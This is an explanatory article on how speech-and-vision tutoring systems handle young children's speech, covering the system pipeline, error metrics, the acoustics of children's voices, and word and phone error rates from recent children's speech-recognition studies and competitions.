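# How reliably speech and vision tutors understand children aged five to eight

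## How a tutor that listens and watches handles a child's turn

Speech and vision tutors are teaching programs that use a microphone to pick up what a child says and sometimes a camera or touchscreen to pick up what the child does. Software uses this input to estimate what the child meant, then plays a reply. These tutors are appealing for children who cannot yet type an answer or read a menu, including many aged five to eight. These ages correspond roughly to kindergarten through third grade in American schools and Years 1 to 4 in England.

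Older classroom software mostly played a recorded question and let the child tap one of several answers, while newer software holds a spoken conversation. According to Education Week (2025), producing an answer takes different knowledge from picking it off a list, where a child can advance with a few lucky guesses. But multiple-choice software left no doubt about which button the child had pressed.

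Most of these products are reading tutors, maths tutors or social robots. A reading tutor follows a child reading aloud and checks the reading against the page. Ello's app does this for ages four to nine, according to its *Learn Math & Reading* listing, and Ello gives the grade range for its reading app as pre-kindergarten to third. A maths tutor poses a problem and waits for the child to say, tap or build the answer. Ello now sells one of these too, and its engineering post *Teaching a child in <1000 ms* (2026) explains a good deal about how it works. Social robots put the microphone, camera and loudspeaker into a body that can move. Miko, a small wheeled robot that families buy for young children, is a current example.

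### From "firteen" to a reply

Suppose a six-year-old sits in front of a mat with thirteen cubes on it. The tutor asks how many cubes there are. The child says "firteen" and points at them.

The exchange is invented, but the equipment exists. *Inspecting Spoken Language Understanding from Kids for Basic Math Learning at Home* (Okur, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) describes a home version of Kid Space, a maths tutor from Intel Labs. This version uses a playmat, a laptop, a clip-on microphone and a depth camera on a tripod.

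The tutor first converts sound and light into numbers. The microphone produces a long string of them, which most recognisers condense before doing anything else. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, takes a 25-millisecond window of sound every 10 milliseconds and records how much energy falls in each of many frequency bands. Each window becomes one frame, so if "firteen" lasts six tenths of a second, it becomes about sixty frames. The camera produces a series of images, and a touchscreen would record the position and time of each touch.

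Most of the sound that reaches the tutor is something other than an answer, such as a chair moving, a sibling talking, or the tutor's own voice from the loudspeaker. Voice activity detection decides which stretches of the continuous audio contain speech and cuts them into clips. It may miss a short, quiet "firteen", and then every later stage runs as if the child had said nothing. It may also end the clip too early because the child stopped halfway to recount. Speech from a child at the next table can also pass the detector, so companies have to train their tools to filter out other voices. Some older systems avoided these problems by giving the child a headset and a key to hold down while talking, which works if the child remembers to hold the key.

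The clip then goes to automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns recorded speech into text. In one common design, the recogniser writes its output a piece at a time, basing each piece on both the sound and what it has already written. Neighbouring words in a long sentence help it recognise an oddly pronounced word, but a one-word answer provides almost no context. The correct output here is "thirteen", but "fourteen", "fifteen" or "for teen" would not be surprising. Many systems pass along only the top-scoring guess, so if "thirteen" came second, the rest of the tutor never receives it.

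Meanwhile, a separate branch of the system processes the images and labels what they show, such as a hand pointing, thirteen cubes, or perhaps which cube the finger is nearest. Kid Space looks for cubes and sticks on the mat (the sticks stand for tens) and for a few whole-body actions, such as jumping or an "air high-five". Pointing is hard to interpret because the child may be showing which cubes the answer refers to, or touching them one by one while still counting.

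A child's intent is what they are trying to do with a turn, such as answering, asking for help or still counting. The language-understanding module uses the transcript to choose an intent label from a fixed list, and adds any detail the tutor needs. In Kid Space, the right output for "thirteen" would be the label *state-number* with the number 13 attached, but "eleven, twelve, thirteen" could fit either *state-number* or *still-counting*. Errors in the recogniser's transcript can also lead to the wrong label. Okur, Fuentes Alba and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Evaluation of a Spoken Dialogue System for Learning Basic Mathematics*, report that the recogniser transcribed a child's "Thirteen flowers" as "sure thing flowers", which the next module classified as a yes.

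The tutor combines speech and vision when it chooses a response. In the school version of Kid Space, a dialogue manager takes in the child's intent, gestures and objects, game events, and the conversation history, then selects the next action. If the action is to speak, the system picks at random from several prewritten sentences of the right type. *Data Augmentation with Paraphrase Generation and Entity Extraction for Multimodal Dialogue System* (2022) explains that the Kid Space character needs the visual input to respond to the correct number of flowerpots. The two inputs can conflict. For example, if a child's pointing hand covers one cube, the speech branch might report thirteen and the vision branch twelve. The designers must decide beforehand which result the tutor should use, or whether it should ask again.

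Ello's tutor runs on a language model that the company calls the converser, which generates actions such as saying something, drawing or starting a game, rather than choosing from a fixed set of sentences. A second model, the planner, reviews the conversation against the lesson's objectives while the child is thinking or talking. When a question is on the screen, the software gives the converser options for helping the child instead of giving the answer. This addresses a problem in an early version, which used a smaller, faster model and kept giving the answer away.

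In the last step, the tutor turns its text reply into synthetic speech, often with an animation. If a child says "firteen", a good reply might be "Yes, thirteen!", which confirms the count and lets the child hear the word said the usual way. The reply also has to come quickly. Ello found that a standard design could leave three or four seconds between sentences, and a six-year-old in a playtest wanted to know why nothing was happening ("It's boring"). The company now aims to respond within a second. The earlier stages make that target harder to meet, because the simplest way to avoid cutting off a slow answer is to wait a little longer after the child's last sound.

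### A chain of modules, or one model

In the example above, a chain of modules processed "firteen", each doing one job and passing its result to the next. Developers can now instead use a single model that takes in audio and produces speech, with no transcript in between.

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, compares the two designs. In the chain, the application can store the transcript, check it before replying, and replace one component without changing the others. In the single-model design, one model interprets the audio, decides what to do and answers aloud. The guide also covers a mixed design, in which a live voice model can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder reasoning to a separate model.

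If a child says "firteen" and a separate speech recogniser writes "thirteen", the transcript omits the *f*, the hesitation and the rising, unsure tone, and no later module can recover them. A single model that works directly on the audio could in principle use all of these. With video, it could also use how the child's finger moved, where a separate gesture module would only report "pointing". But if the single model replies "Not quite, try again" to a correct answer, nobody can look up which step failed. The developer can run a separate recogniser to get a transcript, but its interpretation of the sound may differ from what the model acted on.

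A chain also has practical advantages. Okur, Sahay and their co-workers had recordings from only twelve children at home, and they preferred separate modules partly because these need little data and can run on the family's own computer. Nearly all the measurements in this field require a transcript or a label to check, so they describe chains better than they describe single models.

### Which transcript is the right one

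To score a recogniser, a person first has to listen to the recording and write a reference transcript of what the child said. If the child says "firteen" for "thirteen", a literal transcript keeps the *f* because it records the sounds the child made. An intended transcript uses "thirteen", the word the child was trying to say.

The Pasketti challenge, a 2026 competition to build better recognisers for children's speech, used two sets of labels. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz, gives the example of a child who says something like "uh... eye doh-noh". One set records the words "I don't know", while the other spells out every sound in phonetic symbols, including the "uh". DrivenData, which ran the competition, suggests on its *On Top of Pasketti* page using the word labels for reading and reasoning assessments and the phonetic labels for jobs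 such as screening for atypical speech development.

A maths tutor should transcribe the word the child meant, so that a correct answer counts even if it is mispronounced. A reading tutor also has to distinguish mispronunciations from misreadings. If the page has "thirteen" and the child says "firteen", the tutor should probably accept it. If the child says "thirty", that is a miscue, a departure from the printed text, which the tutor is meant to catch. A recogniser that changes "thirty" to "thirteen" because "thirteen" makes more sense in the sentence hides the error from the teacher.

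### Counting wrong words

The usual score is word error rate (WER). The scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference transcript in whichever way needs the fewest corrections, and then computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference.

Suppose a child says "I can see thirteen cubes on the mat" and the recogniser returns "oh I can see thirty cubes on mat". It has inserted "oh", substituted "thirty" for "thirteen" and deleted "the". That is three errors for the eight words the child said, or 37.5%. Only the wrong number would matter to a maths tutor, but the formula counts all three errors equally. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives important words more weight, but have struggled to agree on one that suits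 every use.

The second example is a real one from the Pasketti test recordings, in which a child said "firetruck" and the recogniser transcribed it as "why do not you wear". The reference has one word and the output has five, so the scorer counts one substitution and four insertions, which gives an error rate of 5 / 1, or 500%. The rate can exceed 100% because N counts only the words in the reference, while a recogniser can insert any number of extra words.

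The exact figure also depends on clerical choices that don't affect how badly the child was misunderstood. "Why do not you wear" is odd English, and the most likely explanation is that the recogniser wrote "why don't you wear" and a clean-up step expanded the contraction, a common step before scoring. Without the expansion, the error would have been 400%. If the transcriber had written "fire truck" as two words, the five-word output would have scored 250%.

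Word error rate (WER) varies widely when answers are short. On a one-word turn, it is either zero or at least 100%, and the children in the Kid Space home trial averaged 2.3 words a turn. A study's overall WER therefore depends on how it combines turns. Pooling the two examples gives eight errors over nine words, or 89%, while averaging their separate rates gives 269%.

Phone error rate applies the same arithmetic to speech sounds. "Thirteen" has five sounds in most American accents, and "firteen" differs from it in one. If a child says "firteen", a recogniser that outputs the sounds of "thirteen" has a phone error rate of 20% against the literal transcript, while a word recogniser that outputs "thirteen" has a word error rate of zero against the intended one.

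### Counting right and wrong detections

Researchers use precision and recall to evaluate a stage that outputs labels, such as "asking for help", "pointing" or "misread this word", because word error rate does not suit labels.

Suppose a child asks for help in ten of a session's fifty turns. The tutor flags eight turns as requests for help, and six of them are genuine. Precision is the share of the tutor's flags that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of genuine requests that it flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all turns classified correctly, would be a poor guide because a tutor that never flagged anything would be right on forty of the fifty turns but miss every request for help.

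The F1 score folds the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With precision at 75% and recall at 60%, F1 in this session is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two figures and stays close to the lower one, so a system can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one case it is sure of. However, F1 doesn't show whether a system tends to flag too much or too little. If precision were 60% and recall 75%, F1 would still be 67%, but the tutor would interrupt more often with unwanted help and miss fewer of the children who are stuck.

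## Why the speech of five- to eight-year-olds is hard to recognise

Most speech recognisers are trained on recordings of adults, and a six-year-old's speech differs from an adult's in pitch, pronunciation, grammar and how much is said at a time. Pronunciation improves quickly between five and eight, but the voice itself changes much more slowly. Short answers hinder recognition about as much as age does, and how briefly a child answers depends partly on what the tutor asks.

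### A short tube and a high voice

Speech begins as a buzz from the vocal folds. The buzz travels through the throat and mouth, or vocal tract, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The strengthened frequencies are called resonances, or formants, and the lowest two or three largely determine which vowel a listener hears.

The simplest model of the vocal tract is a straight tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Its lowest resonance is

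F = c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound, about 35,000 cm per second in the vocal tract, and L is the length of the tube. The next two resonances are three and five times as high. *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices* applies the same model to children.

In a 17 cm tube, about the length of a man's vocal tract, the lowest resonance is 35,000 / 68, or 515 Hz, and the next two are at 1,544 and 2,574 Hz. In a 12 cm tube, the lowest is 35,000 / 48, or 729 Hz, and the next two are at 2,188 and 3,646 Hz. The shorter tube raises every resonance by 42%.

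Twelve centimetres is a reasonable approximation of vocal tract length for children aged five to eight. *On Short-Time Estimation of Vocal Tract Length from Formant Frequencies* gives an average of about 8 cm at birth, and *Anatomic development of the upper airway during the first five years* found about 3 cm of growth by age five.

A recogniser trained on adult speech has learned to link energy at certain frequencies with certain sounds. In the tube model, the lowest resonance of a child's most neutral vowel, the "uh" that begins "about", is 729 Hz, close to that of a man's "ah" in "father". The higher resonances still differ, so the vowel may still be recognisable, but the whole pattern is rare in the recogniser's training data. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives average tract lengths of about 18 cm in men and 15 cm in women. By the tube formula, a woman's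 resonances are then 20% higher than a man's, and those of a child with a 12 cm tract are another 25% higher than hers. Training on adults of both sexes doesn't cover that further 25%.

High pitch makes the resonances harder to find. A steady vowel has energy only at multiples of its pitch, called harmonics, so a resonance shows up only where a harmonic falls. A man speaking at 125 Hz produces a harmonic every 125 Hz. At ages six and seven, the average pitch was 243 Hz for boys and 259 Hz for girls in *Normative study of vocal acoustic parameters from children*, which recorded thirty of each. At 250 Hz, the harmonics are twice as far apart as the man's, at 250, 500, 750 Hz and so on. If the child's mouth has a resonance at 625 Hz, the recording has no energy there, only fairly strong harmonics at 500 and 750 Hz. According to *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* (2025), measuring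 resonances can be difficult or even impossible without closely spaced harmonics or some noise in the voice.

Both problems persist at age eight. Average pitch at ages eight and nine was still about 230 Hz in the same study, and the vocal tract still has several centimetres to grow.

### What is left after training on children

Yeung and Alwan (2018), in *On the Difficulties of Automatic Speech Recognition for Kindergarten-Aged Children*, tested whether recognisers struggle with young children only because they have been trained on too little child speech. If so, training them on children should fix the problem. They trained a separate recogniser for each American grade from kindergarten to tenth, using the same number of recordings each time, and tested it on other children from the same grade. Each recogniser had the easy task of picking the right word from a list of 208.

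The kindergarten recogniser got 26.9% of the words wrong, compared with 14.6% in first grade, about 10% in second and third, and under 6% from fourth grade on. These were small recognisers of a type no longer used, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison between grades is more useful today. None of the recognisers was trained on adult speech, so a bias towards adult voices can't explain why five-year-olds were so much harder to recognise than ten-year-olds.

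Yeung and Alwan also measured how a mismatch in age between the speakers used for training and the children being tested affects errors. A recogniser trained on tenth graders, who are fifteen or sixteen, got 43.6% of the kindergartners' words wrong. Stretching the frequency scale to allow for the kindergartners' shorter vocal tracts, a standard correction at the time, reduced this to about 35%. Training on first graders reduced it to 23.1%, which was better than training on kindergartners. Yeung and Alwan's explanation is that first graders sound almost the same as kindergartners but speak more consistently, so their recordings make better training examples.

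A five-year-old is still learning to coordinate tongue, lips and breath, and may say the same word differently from one minute to the next. Shivakumar and Narayanan (2022), in *End to end neural systems for automatic children speech recognition*, cite greater variation, both within one child's speech and between children, as a reason children are harder to recognise than adults. Recognisers seem to get consonants wrong most often. When Yeung and Alwan's kindergarten recogniser missed a one-syllable word, the word it produced instead had a similar vowel about three times in four.

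### "Tup", "nana" and "pasketti"

Children also mispronounce words in regular ways. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* lists several. In velar fronting, a child makes *k* and *g* with the front of the tongue instead of the back, so "cup" becomes "tup". Dropping an unstressed syllable turns "banana" into "nana". Swapping sounds turns "elephant" into "ephelant". In "pasketti", the *s* of "spaghetti" moves to the middle of the word and the *g* becomes a *k*.

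Children outgrow these patterns at different ages. On the charts that speech therapists use, most children have outgrown velar fronting and dropped syllables by about four, so among six-year-olds these occur mainly in children whose speech is developing late. Swapped sounds in long words last a little longer. *W* for *r* ("wice" for "rice") and *f* for *th* ("firteen") often persist into the first years of school and have usually gone by about eight, though many adult Londoners also use *f* for *th*.

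*Understanding Children's Speech Productions*, by Yu, Bagga and Johnson, compared how well adult listeners and a version of Siri recognised young children's words. The recordings were of the same twelve children saying 32 single words at two and a half, three and a half, and five and a half. The adults did better than Siri at every age, so the recordings contained enough information to identify many words that Siri missed.

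A recogniser that accepted common childish pronunciations, such as "tup" for "cup", would still make most of its mistakes with young children. *Analysis of phone errors in computer recognition of children's speech*, by Fringi, Lehman and Russell, contrasts two possible explanations for these mistakes, that children mispronounce sounds in predictable ways and that their speech sounds are more variable in general. Their *Evidence of Phonological Processes in Automatic Recognition of Children's Speech* compares the sounds that a recogniser confused for children aged five to nine with those it confused for adults. Some of the extra confusions matched known developmental patterns, but these accounted for only a relatively small part of the problem.

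### Restarts, odd grammar and one-word answers

A child working out an answer may say "there's thir... no, eleven... there's thirteen". An adult skips the false starts without noticing, but a recogniser has to write something for "thir", and "there" is a reasonable guess. Restarts probably become less common in reading aloud as children stop sounding out each word. They may remain common in maths lessons, because the problems get harder as children progress.

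Young children's grammar makes their speech harder to recognise because recognisers use neighbouring words to identify unclear ones. "I goed there" is normal for a five-year-old but rare in the adult text and speech that recognisers are trained on, so a recogniser will favour "I go there" or "I good there". Most forms like "goed" fade over the early school years. Invented words and names from games and cartoons cause the same difficulty at any age.

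One-word answers give a recogniser no neighbouring words to use as context, and collections of children's speech don't always include them. For *ChildMandarin*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 397 Chinese children aged three to five and left out every segment shorter than three characters because it had too little context to be useful for training. That makes sense for training a general recogniser, but a tutor that asks "How many?" will get many answers this short.

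### Ranking the causes

These difficulties occur together, and many of them change with age, so a developer can't tell from a chart of errors falling as children grow whether to work on pitch, pronunciation or noise. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025) tried to separate the effects of these difficulties in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*.

The researchers used two collections of American children's speech. CSLU Kids, which Yeung and Alwan used under an older name, has about 1,100 children from kindergarten to tenth grade reading words and sentences aloud. My Science Tutor, or MyST, has 1,371 children talking to a tutor about science. MyST doesn't record each child's age, so the causal analysis uses only CSLU Kids, with 993 children and 38 hours of speech. This speech is rather clean because the researchers kept only recordings marked "good", about two thirds of the total. They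 dropped recordings in which a child added something or missed the word, which a tutor also has to handle.

Four recognisers transcribed the recordings. Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned patterns from untranscribed audio, then trained on transcribed audiobooks. Whisper and MMS learned from very large, less tidy collections of speech. The Whisper model was one of the smaller versions, with 244 million parameters.

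The next step was a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Age, gender, background noise, the number of words in the recording and the child's pronunciation all have arrows to errors, meaning substituted, deleted and inserted words. Age and word difficulty, measured by how rare a word is in six collections of text, have arrows to pronunciation. The written rules also include an arrow from word difficulty straight to errors, but the formula for the calculation omits it.

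Pronunciation needed a number too, and the study used a standard one:

goodness of pronunciation = log [ P(intended sound) / P(best-matching sound) ]

P is the probability that an acoustic model assigns to a sound, given the recording. The score is zero if the intended sound fits best and negative if another fits better. Because the score comes from an acoustic model, it may fall for an unusual voice as well as for an unusual pronunciation.

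For each arrow, the researchers estimated an average causal effect, which is how much the errors would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same. For substitutions by unadapted Whisper, the effect was −5.10 for the number of words, −3.25 for age, −1.25 for pronunciation and −1.21 for noise, so errors fell with longer recordings, older children, better pronunciation and cleaner sound. Gender had the smallest effect, at 0.62. The order was much the same for the other three recognisers, with some exceptions. For example, noise mattered more than age for words that MMS inserted. The version in the journal *Computer Speech & Language* also puts age and number of words first, followed by noise and pronunciation. Pronunciation depended more on the difficulty of the words than on the child's age.

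The researchers acknowledge that drawing the arrows by hand builds their assumptions into the answer. *Causal Structure Discovery for Error Diagnostics of Children's ASR*, also from 2025 and by the same three authors, instead uses two algorithms to infer the arrows for Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0. The algorithms test which factors are still related when others are held constant. Both produced the same graph, which has no arrow from gender to errors. Age has a direct arrow only to substitutions, noise only to insertions, and the number of words to both substitutions and deletions. The number of words still had a larger effect than age.

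Both papers cover children from five to sixteen, and such a wide range makes a large effect of age more likely. The ranking might differ among children aged five to eight only. Still, the big drop after kindergarten suggests that a single year can make a big difference among the youngest children.

### The figures by grade

The table shows word error rates, in per cent, from Singh and colleagues' first study. The fifth column counts only the words that Whisper inserted, and the last shows Whisper's results after fine-tuning on MyST.

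| Grade (approximate age) | Wav2Vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper | Whisper, inserted words | Whisper, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten (5–6) | 66.8 | 71.6 | 84.6 | 47.4 | 62.8 |
| 1 (6–7) | 42.4 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 10.2 | 45.9 |
| 2 (7–8) | 36.1 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 6.1 | 40.7 |
| 3 (8–9) | 30.4 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 4.8 | 43.6 |
| 5 (10–11) | 22.3 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 2.7 | 33.4 |
| 6 (11–12) | 64.6 | 53.3 | 30.3 | 9.0 | 57.2 |

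MMS did worst throughout, with 122.4% in kindergarten and 85.8% in first grade.

Whisper was the best of the four models in every grade except kindergarten, where it came third because it added nearly one word for every two that the children said. It substituted no more words there than the other models did (34.8%, against 46.8% for Wav2Vec 2.0). Whisper bases each piece of text partly on the text it has already produced, so it can continue with plausible words when the sound is unclear. For a tutor, this may be worse than an obvious failure, since the result can look like a real answer.

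The four recognisers also failed on different recordings. Choosing the best of their transcripts for each recording would have reduced the kindergarten word error rate only to 42.5%, and no product can do this because it requires already knowing what the child said.

### The jump at grade 6

Between fifth and sixth grade, Whisper's error rate rises from 18.7% to 30.3% and that of Wav2Vec 2.0 nearly triples. This is because the reading material changed, not because the older children are harder to understand. Children up to fifth grade read one set of prompts, and older children read another that consisted mostly of single words. The error counts fit this explanation, since no recogniser deleted any words from sixth grade up. When a child says only one word and the recogniser outputs anything, the scorer counts no deletion.

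This is confounding, in which a second factor changes along with the one under study and distorts its apparent effect. Anyone who plotted errors against age without looking at the prompts would conclude that speech gets harder to recognise at eleven. The hand-drawn causal graph doesn't fully correct for this either, because it treats age and number of words as unrelated, when in these recordings the child's grade largely determined the number of words. The calculation can still separate the two effects where children of the same age read both long and short prompts, but the upper grades had few long prompts.

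In Yeung and Alwan's older experiment, which used single words from the same collection at every grade, the jump disappears, with 4.6% of words wrong in fifth grade and 4.8% in sixth. Errors still fall steeply from kindergarten to first grade. So the prompts explain the rise in errors at age eleven but not the high error rate at five.

A kindergartner who answers "thirteen" combines the hardest age with the hardest length.

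### Why fine-tuning on children made some results worse

Fine-tuning on MyST lowered Whisper's kindergarten error rate from 84.6% to 62.8% but raised it from 37.5% to 45.9% in first grade and from 28.0% to 40.7% in second. The kindergarten gain came entirely from a fall in inserted words from 47.4% to 20.6%, while substitutions rose slightly. Fine-tuning seems to have reduced the amount of text Whisper made up without improving its recognition of five-year-olds' speech.

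The children in MyST were in grades 3 to 5, or about eight to eleven years old, which makes it a poor match for first graders. (One passage in the study gives grades 5 to 8, but its description of the data and the list of corpora in *ChildMandarin* both give 3 to 5.) Age can't be the whole reason, though, because the results also got worse in grades 3, 4 and 5, which MyST covers. The kind of speech is a likelier cause. MyST children talked about science in conversation, using a close microphone and a push-to-talk button, as The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* describes. CSLU children read out prompts, many of them short. A model that adapts to conversation can lose some of its ability to recognise read prompts.

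The study's preprint gives inconsistent results for fine-tuning. Its text reports an improvement at each age, and its summary table gives fine-tuned Whisper an overall error rate of 25.2% on CSLU Kids, slightly better than before fine-tuning. But the lowest error rate for that model in the table by grade is 31.7%, and an average can't be lower than every number that goes into it. The grade table is more believable because its substitutions, deletions and insertions add up to the totals, which they often don't in the summary table.

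This also qualifies the study's claim that fine-tuning makes recognisers less sensitive to age. The gap between kindergarten and fifth grade shrank from 66 percentage points to 29, but about 40% of that reduction came from recognisers doing worse on fifth graders' speech. Fine-tuning hardly changed their sensitivity to short recordings. In the later paper, the effect of the number of words on Whisper's substitutions was −4.76 before fine-tuning and −4.80 after.

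Fine-tuning can still help. The Learning Agency found that it cut Whisper's errors by 12–30% on new recordings from the collection used for training. A school would need to know how well the model works on other recordings, from children of the right age answering the tutor's own questions. Broader training data may help. DrivenData's newest word model was trained on speech from more than 3,600 children in many settings, and it gets about one word in nine wrong at ages five to seven on the company's own test set.

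## Word error rates by age and in classrooms

As of late 2026, the best open recogniser for children's speech gets about 11% of words wrong for children aged five to seven when tested on clips from its developers' own collection. Similar models get about 20% wrong when some of the recordings come from unfamiliar sources, and nearly half wrong in noisy classrooms. These figures come from the Pasketti project, which included the 2026 competition and the models DrivenData released after it.

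### The recordings and the winning entries

Flasterstein and colleagues put the competition's data at 560,000 utterances, or more than 515 hours, an average of just over three seconds per utterance. *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026) lists fourteen source collections for the word track. In some, children read aloud or talk to a robot in a classroom, and in others they tell stories from pictures or say words for a speech clinician. Few of the existing recordings had phonetic labels, so DrivenData had its own team transcribe 253 hours of speech, 164 of them phonetically.

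The three prize winners in the word track all fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and had word error rates of 19.4%, 19.5% and 19.8%. In Qwen3-ASR, an audio encoder turns the sound into numbers and a language model turns those into words. The winning models made fewer than half as many errors as either Whisper or KidWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on children's speech.

Kotaro Watanabe, who came first, worked mainly on the training data, which mixed useful clips with bad ones. Watanabe fine-tuned a different recogniser, Nvidia's Parakeet, and treated a high error rate on a clip as a sign that the clip was bad. Watanabe then made several training sets with stricter and looser error-rate cut-offs, fine-tuned Qwen on each, and averaged the resulting models. Averaging lowered the error rate on the public part of the test from 19.8% to 18.9%.

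In the phonetic track, the winners combined many models, most of them built on Microsoft's WavLM, and found no clear advantage in adding a language model. This is to be expected, since a language model can help identify the word "thirteen" from the rest of the sentence but can't show whether the child began it with an *f*. Cheng Huige's winning entry used eleven models and got 25.6% of the phonetic characters wrong.

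Eleven models are too many to run on a classroom tablet. *Edge Phoneme Recognition for Children's Speech through Age-Aware Training* (Arboleda, Hjelmeset and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model that runs offline on an Android phone, so children's recordings stay on the device. Its error rate was 30.6% on the researchers' own validation recordings, while the second-placed team's was 26.1% on the competition's hidden test. Because the recordings differ, the true gap could be wider or narrower.

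### Ages five to seven by two measures

After the competition, DrivenData retrained the winning approaches on more data and released two models, one for word transcription and one for phonetic transcription. It trained the word model on 372 hours of speech. The phonetic model is a single WavLM trained on 116 hours of phonetically transcribed speech from about 1,700 children. DrivenData also trained this model to output words, so that it could include another 371 hours of speech that had only word labels.

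The table gives their error rates in per cent. The last column is for PhoneticXeus, a leading open phone recogniser that DrivenData used for comparison.

| Age | Word model, word error rate | Phonetic model, phone error rate | PhoneticXeus, phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31 | 36 | 66 |
| 5–7 | 11 | 32 | 52 |
| 8–11 | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| 12 and over | 5 | 16 | 42 |

Five- to seven-year-olds are almost as easy to recognise as eight- to eleven-year-olds when measured by word error rate, but nearly as hard as three-year-olds when measured by phone error rate. A model with a phone error rate of 32% gets an average of 1.6 of the five sounds in "thirteen" wrong.

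Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. Word labels record the words the child intended, so a model that writes "thirteen" for "firteen" is marked correct, and it can use the rest of the sentence to infer the word. The phonetic model must transcribe the *f*. In one test clip, a child said "open up" and a competition model produced something like "moo en dip ee in", an error rate of 111%.

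The phonetic model also had less than a third as much speech with the right labels. The two tracks use different mixes of recordings, which can matter more than age. One of the larger models that Arboleda and colleagues trained got 41% of characters wrong at ages five to seven but 33% at three and four. Children's speech doesn't get less clear at five, so the most likely explanation is that the older group's recordings were harder to transcribe.

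The 5% at age twelve and over is misleading for a similar reason. Li reports that this group's recordings in the word track are all single words from pronunciation tasks. Parakeet got 41% of these words wrong before it was trained on children's speech from the same sources, and about 5% wrong afterwards. The model might have improved this much by learning a narrow task, since teenagers' voices can't explain a change that large. Li warns against attributing any of the differences between age groups to age alone.

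The 11% word error rate for ages five to seven excludes eight-year-olds and combines results for five-year-olds with those for seven-year-olds, whose speech is probably much easier to recognise. The 8–10% that DrivenData quotes for professional human transcribers is a benchmark for adult speech, so it is not directly comparable. The model cards, which are information sheets published with the models, break results down by speech disorder, race, sex, setting and source collection. These breakdowns are more relevant than the age chart to a school with many bilingual pupils or a noisy room.

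### Familiar and unfamiliar recordings

Competitors' models often scored much worse on the hidden test than on their own validation data. ZFTurbo's *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* reports that one model had a word error rate of 10.1% on recordings set aside from the training data and 20.4% on the hidden test. Another competitor complains of the same problem in *Noisy Classroom Data*, a forum thread started by nchuzhoy. The organisers replied that some sources appeared only in the training data and others only in the test, which probably explains the gap.

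Parakeet shows the same gap. Li fine-tuned it with adapters, which are small trainable layers added to the frozen model. It got 12.5% of words wrong on children who were not in the training data but came from the same collections. Watanabe also fine-tuned the same version with adapters, and it got 23.5% wrong on the public part of the hidden test.

DrivenData's 11% comes from held-out recordings, but these probably come from the same collections as the training data. If so, a new school should expect a higher error rate, because it has its own microphones and rooms, and the tutor's questions won't match those in any research collection.

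### Why one model has many error rates

The most popular test of children's speech recognition, MyST, hardly covers this age group, because its recordings of children talking to a science tutor start at about age eight. *CHSER* (2025), which pools four collections to study error correction, gives ages of six to eleven for CMU Kids, in which children read sentences aloud, and four to nine for the Ohio Child Speech Corpus, which has 303 children and 156 hours of speech. The Ohio collection is a better match for a tutor aimed at six-year-olds, but developers keep using MyST because it is large and they can compare their results with many earlier ones.

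*KIRA* (2026) describes a system for screening children's reading. Its developers tested seven open recognisers on MyST "as a proxy for our target population". Error rates ran from 13.9% for one of three Parakeet models to 38.1% for Whisper's large version. Fine-tuning reduced the error rate to 8.8% for that Parakeet model and 9.0% for one about half its size, which the developers take as a sign that more data would help more than a bigger model. The 8.8% rate is a good result for nine-year-olds discussing science, but it is little evidence of how accurately the model would transcribe a first grader reading a list of words.

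Utterance length explains part of the difference in word error rates between collections. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) compares several recognisers on two Dutch collections, JASMIN and DART. Word error rates ranged from 5% to 24% on JASMIN and from 70% to 111% on DART, and fine-tuning the models didn't close the gap. The best model on JASMIN had a word error rate of 5% and made at least one error in 27% of utterances, which is consistent with utterances of several words. The best model on DART had a word error rate of 70% and made at least one error in 63% of utterances. These two figures are so close that many of the DART utterances must be very short, perhaps single words.

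According to The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*, error rates are lower when children read aloud than in storytelling, interviews or free play, where they repeat themselves and use their own words. MyST, which the overview treats as classroom speech, was recorded with a close microphone and a push-to-talk button, so it is a poor guide to how well a recogniser works with a tablet in the middle of a table.

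| Recogniser | Word error rate on easier recordings | Word error rate on harder recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, not adapted | 14.9% on MyST (*KIRA*) | 34.2% on Pasketti, ages 5–7 (Li) |
| Parakeet with adapters | 12.5% on familiar sources (Li) | 23.5% on the hidden test (Flasterstein and colleagues) |
| A fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR | 10.1% on the entrant's validation set (ZFTurbo) | 20.4% on the hidden test (ZFTurbo) |
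| A Dutch Wav2Vec 2.0 | 23.6% on JASMIN (*Transcribing Children's Speech*) | 111.1% on DART (*Transcribing Children's Speech*) |

MyST contains wrong transcripts and badly recorded clips, so researchers remove some of it before testing. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) follows a common procedure, which drops clips that earlier researchers flagged as poor, clips longer than thirty seconds and clips of fewer than three words. The word minimum excludes one- and two-word answers, such as "thirteen" and "I dunno". About 92% of the transcribed speech remains after all three steps.

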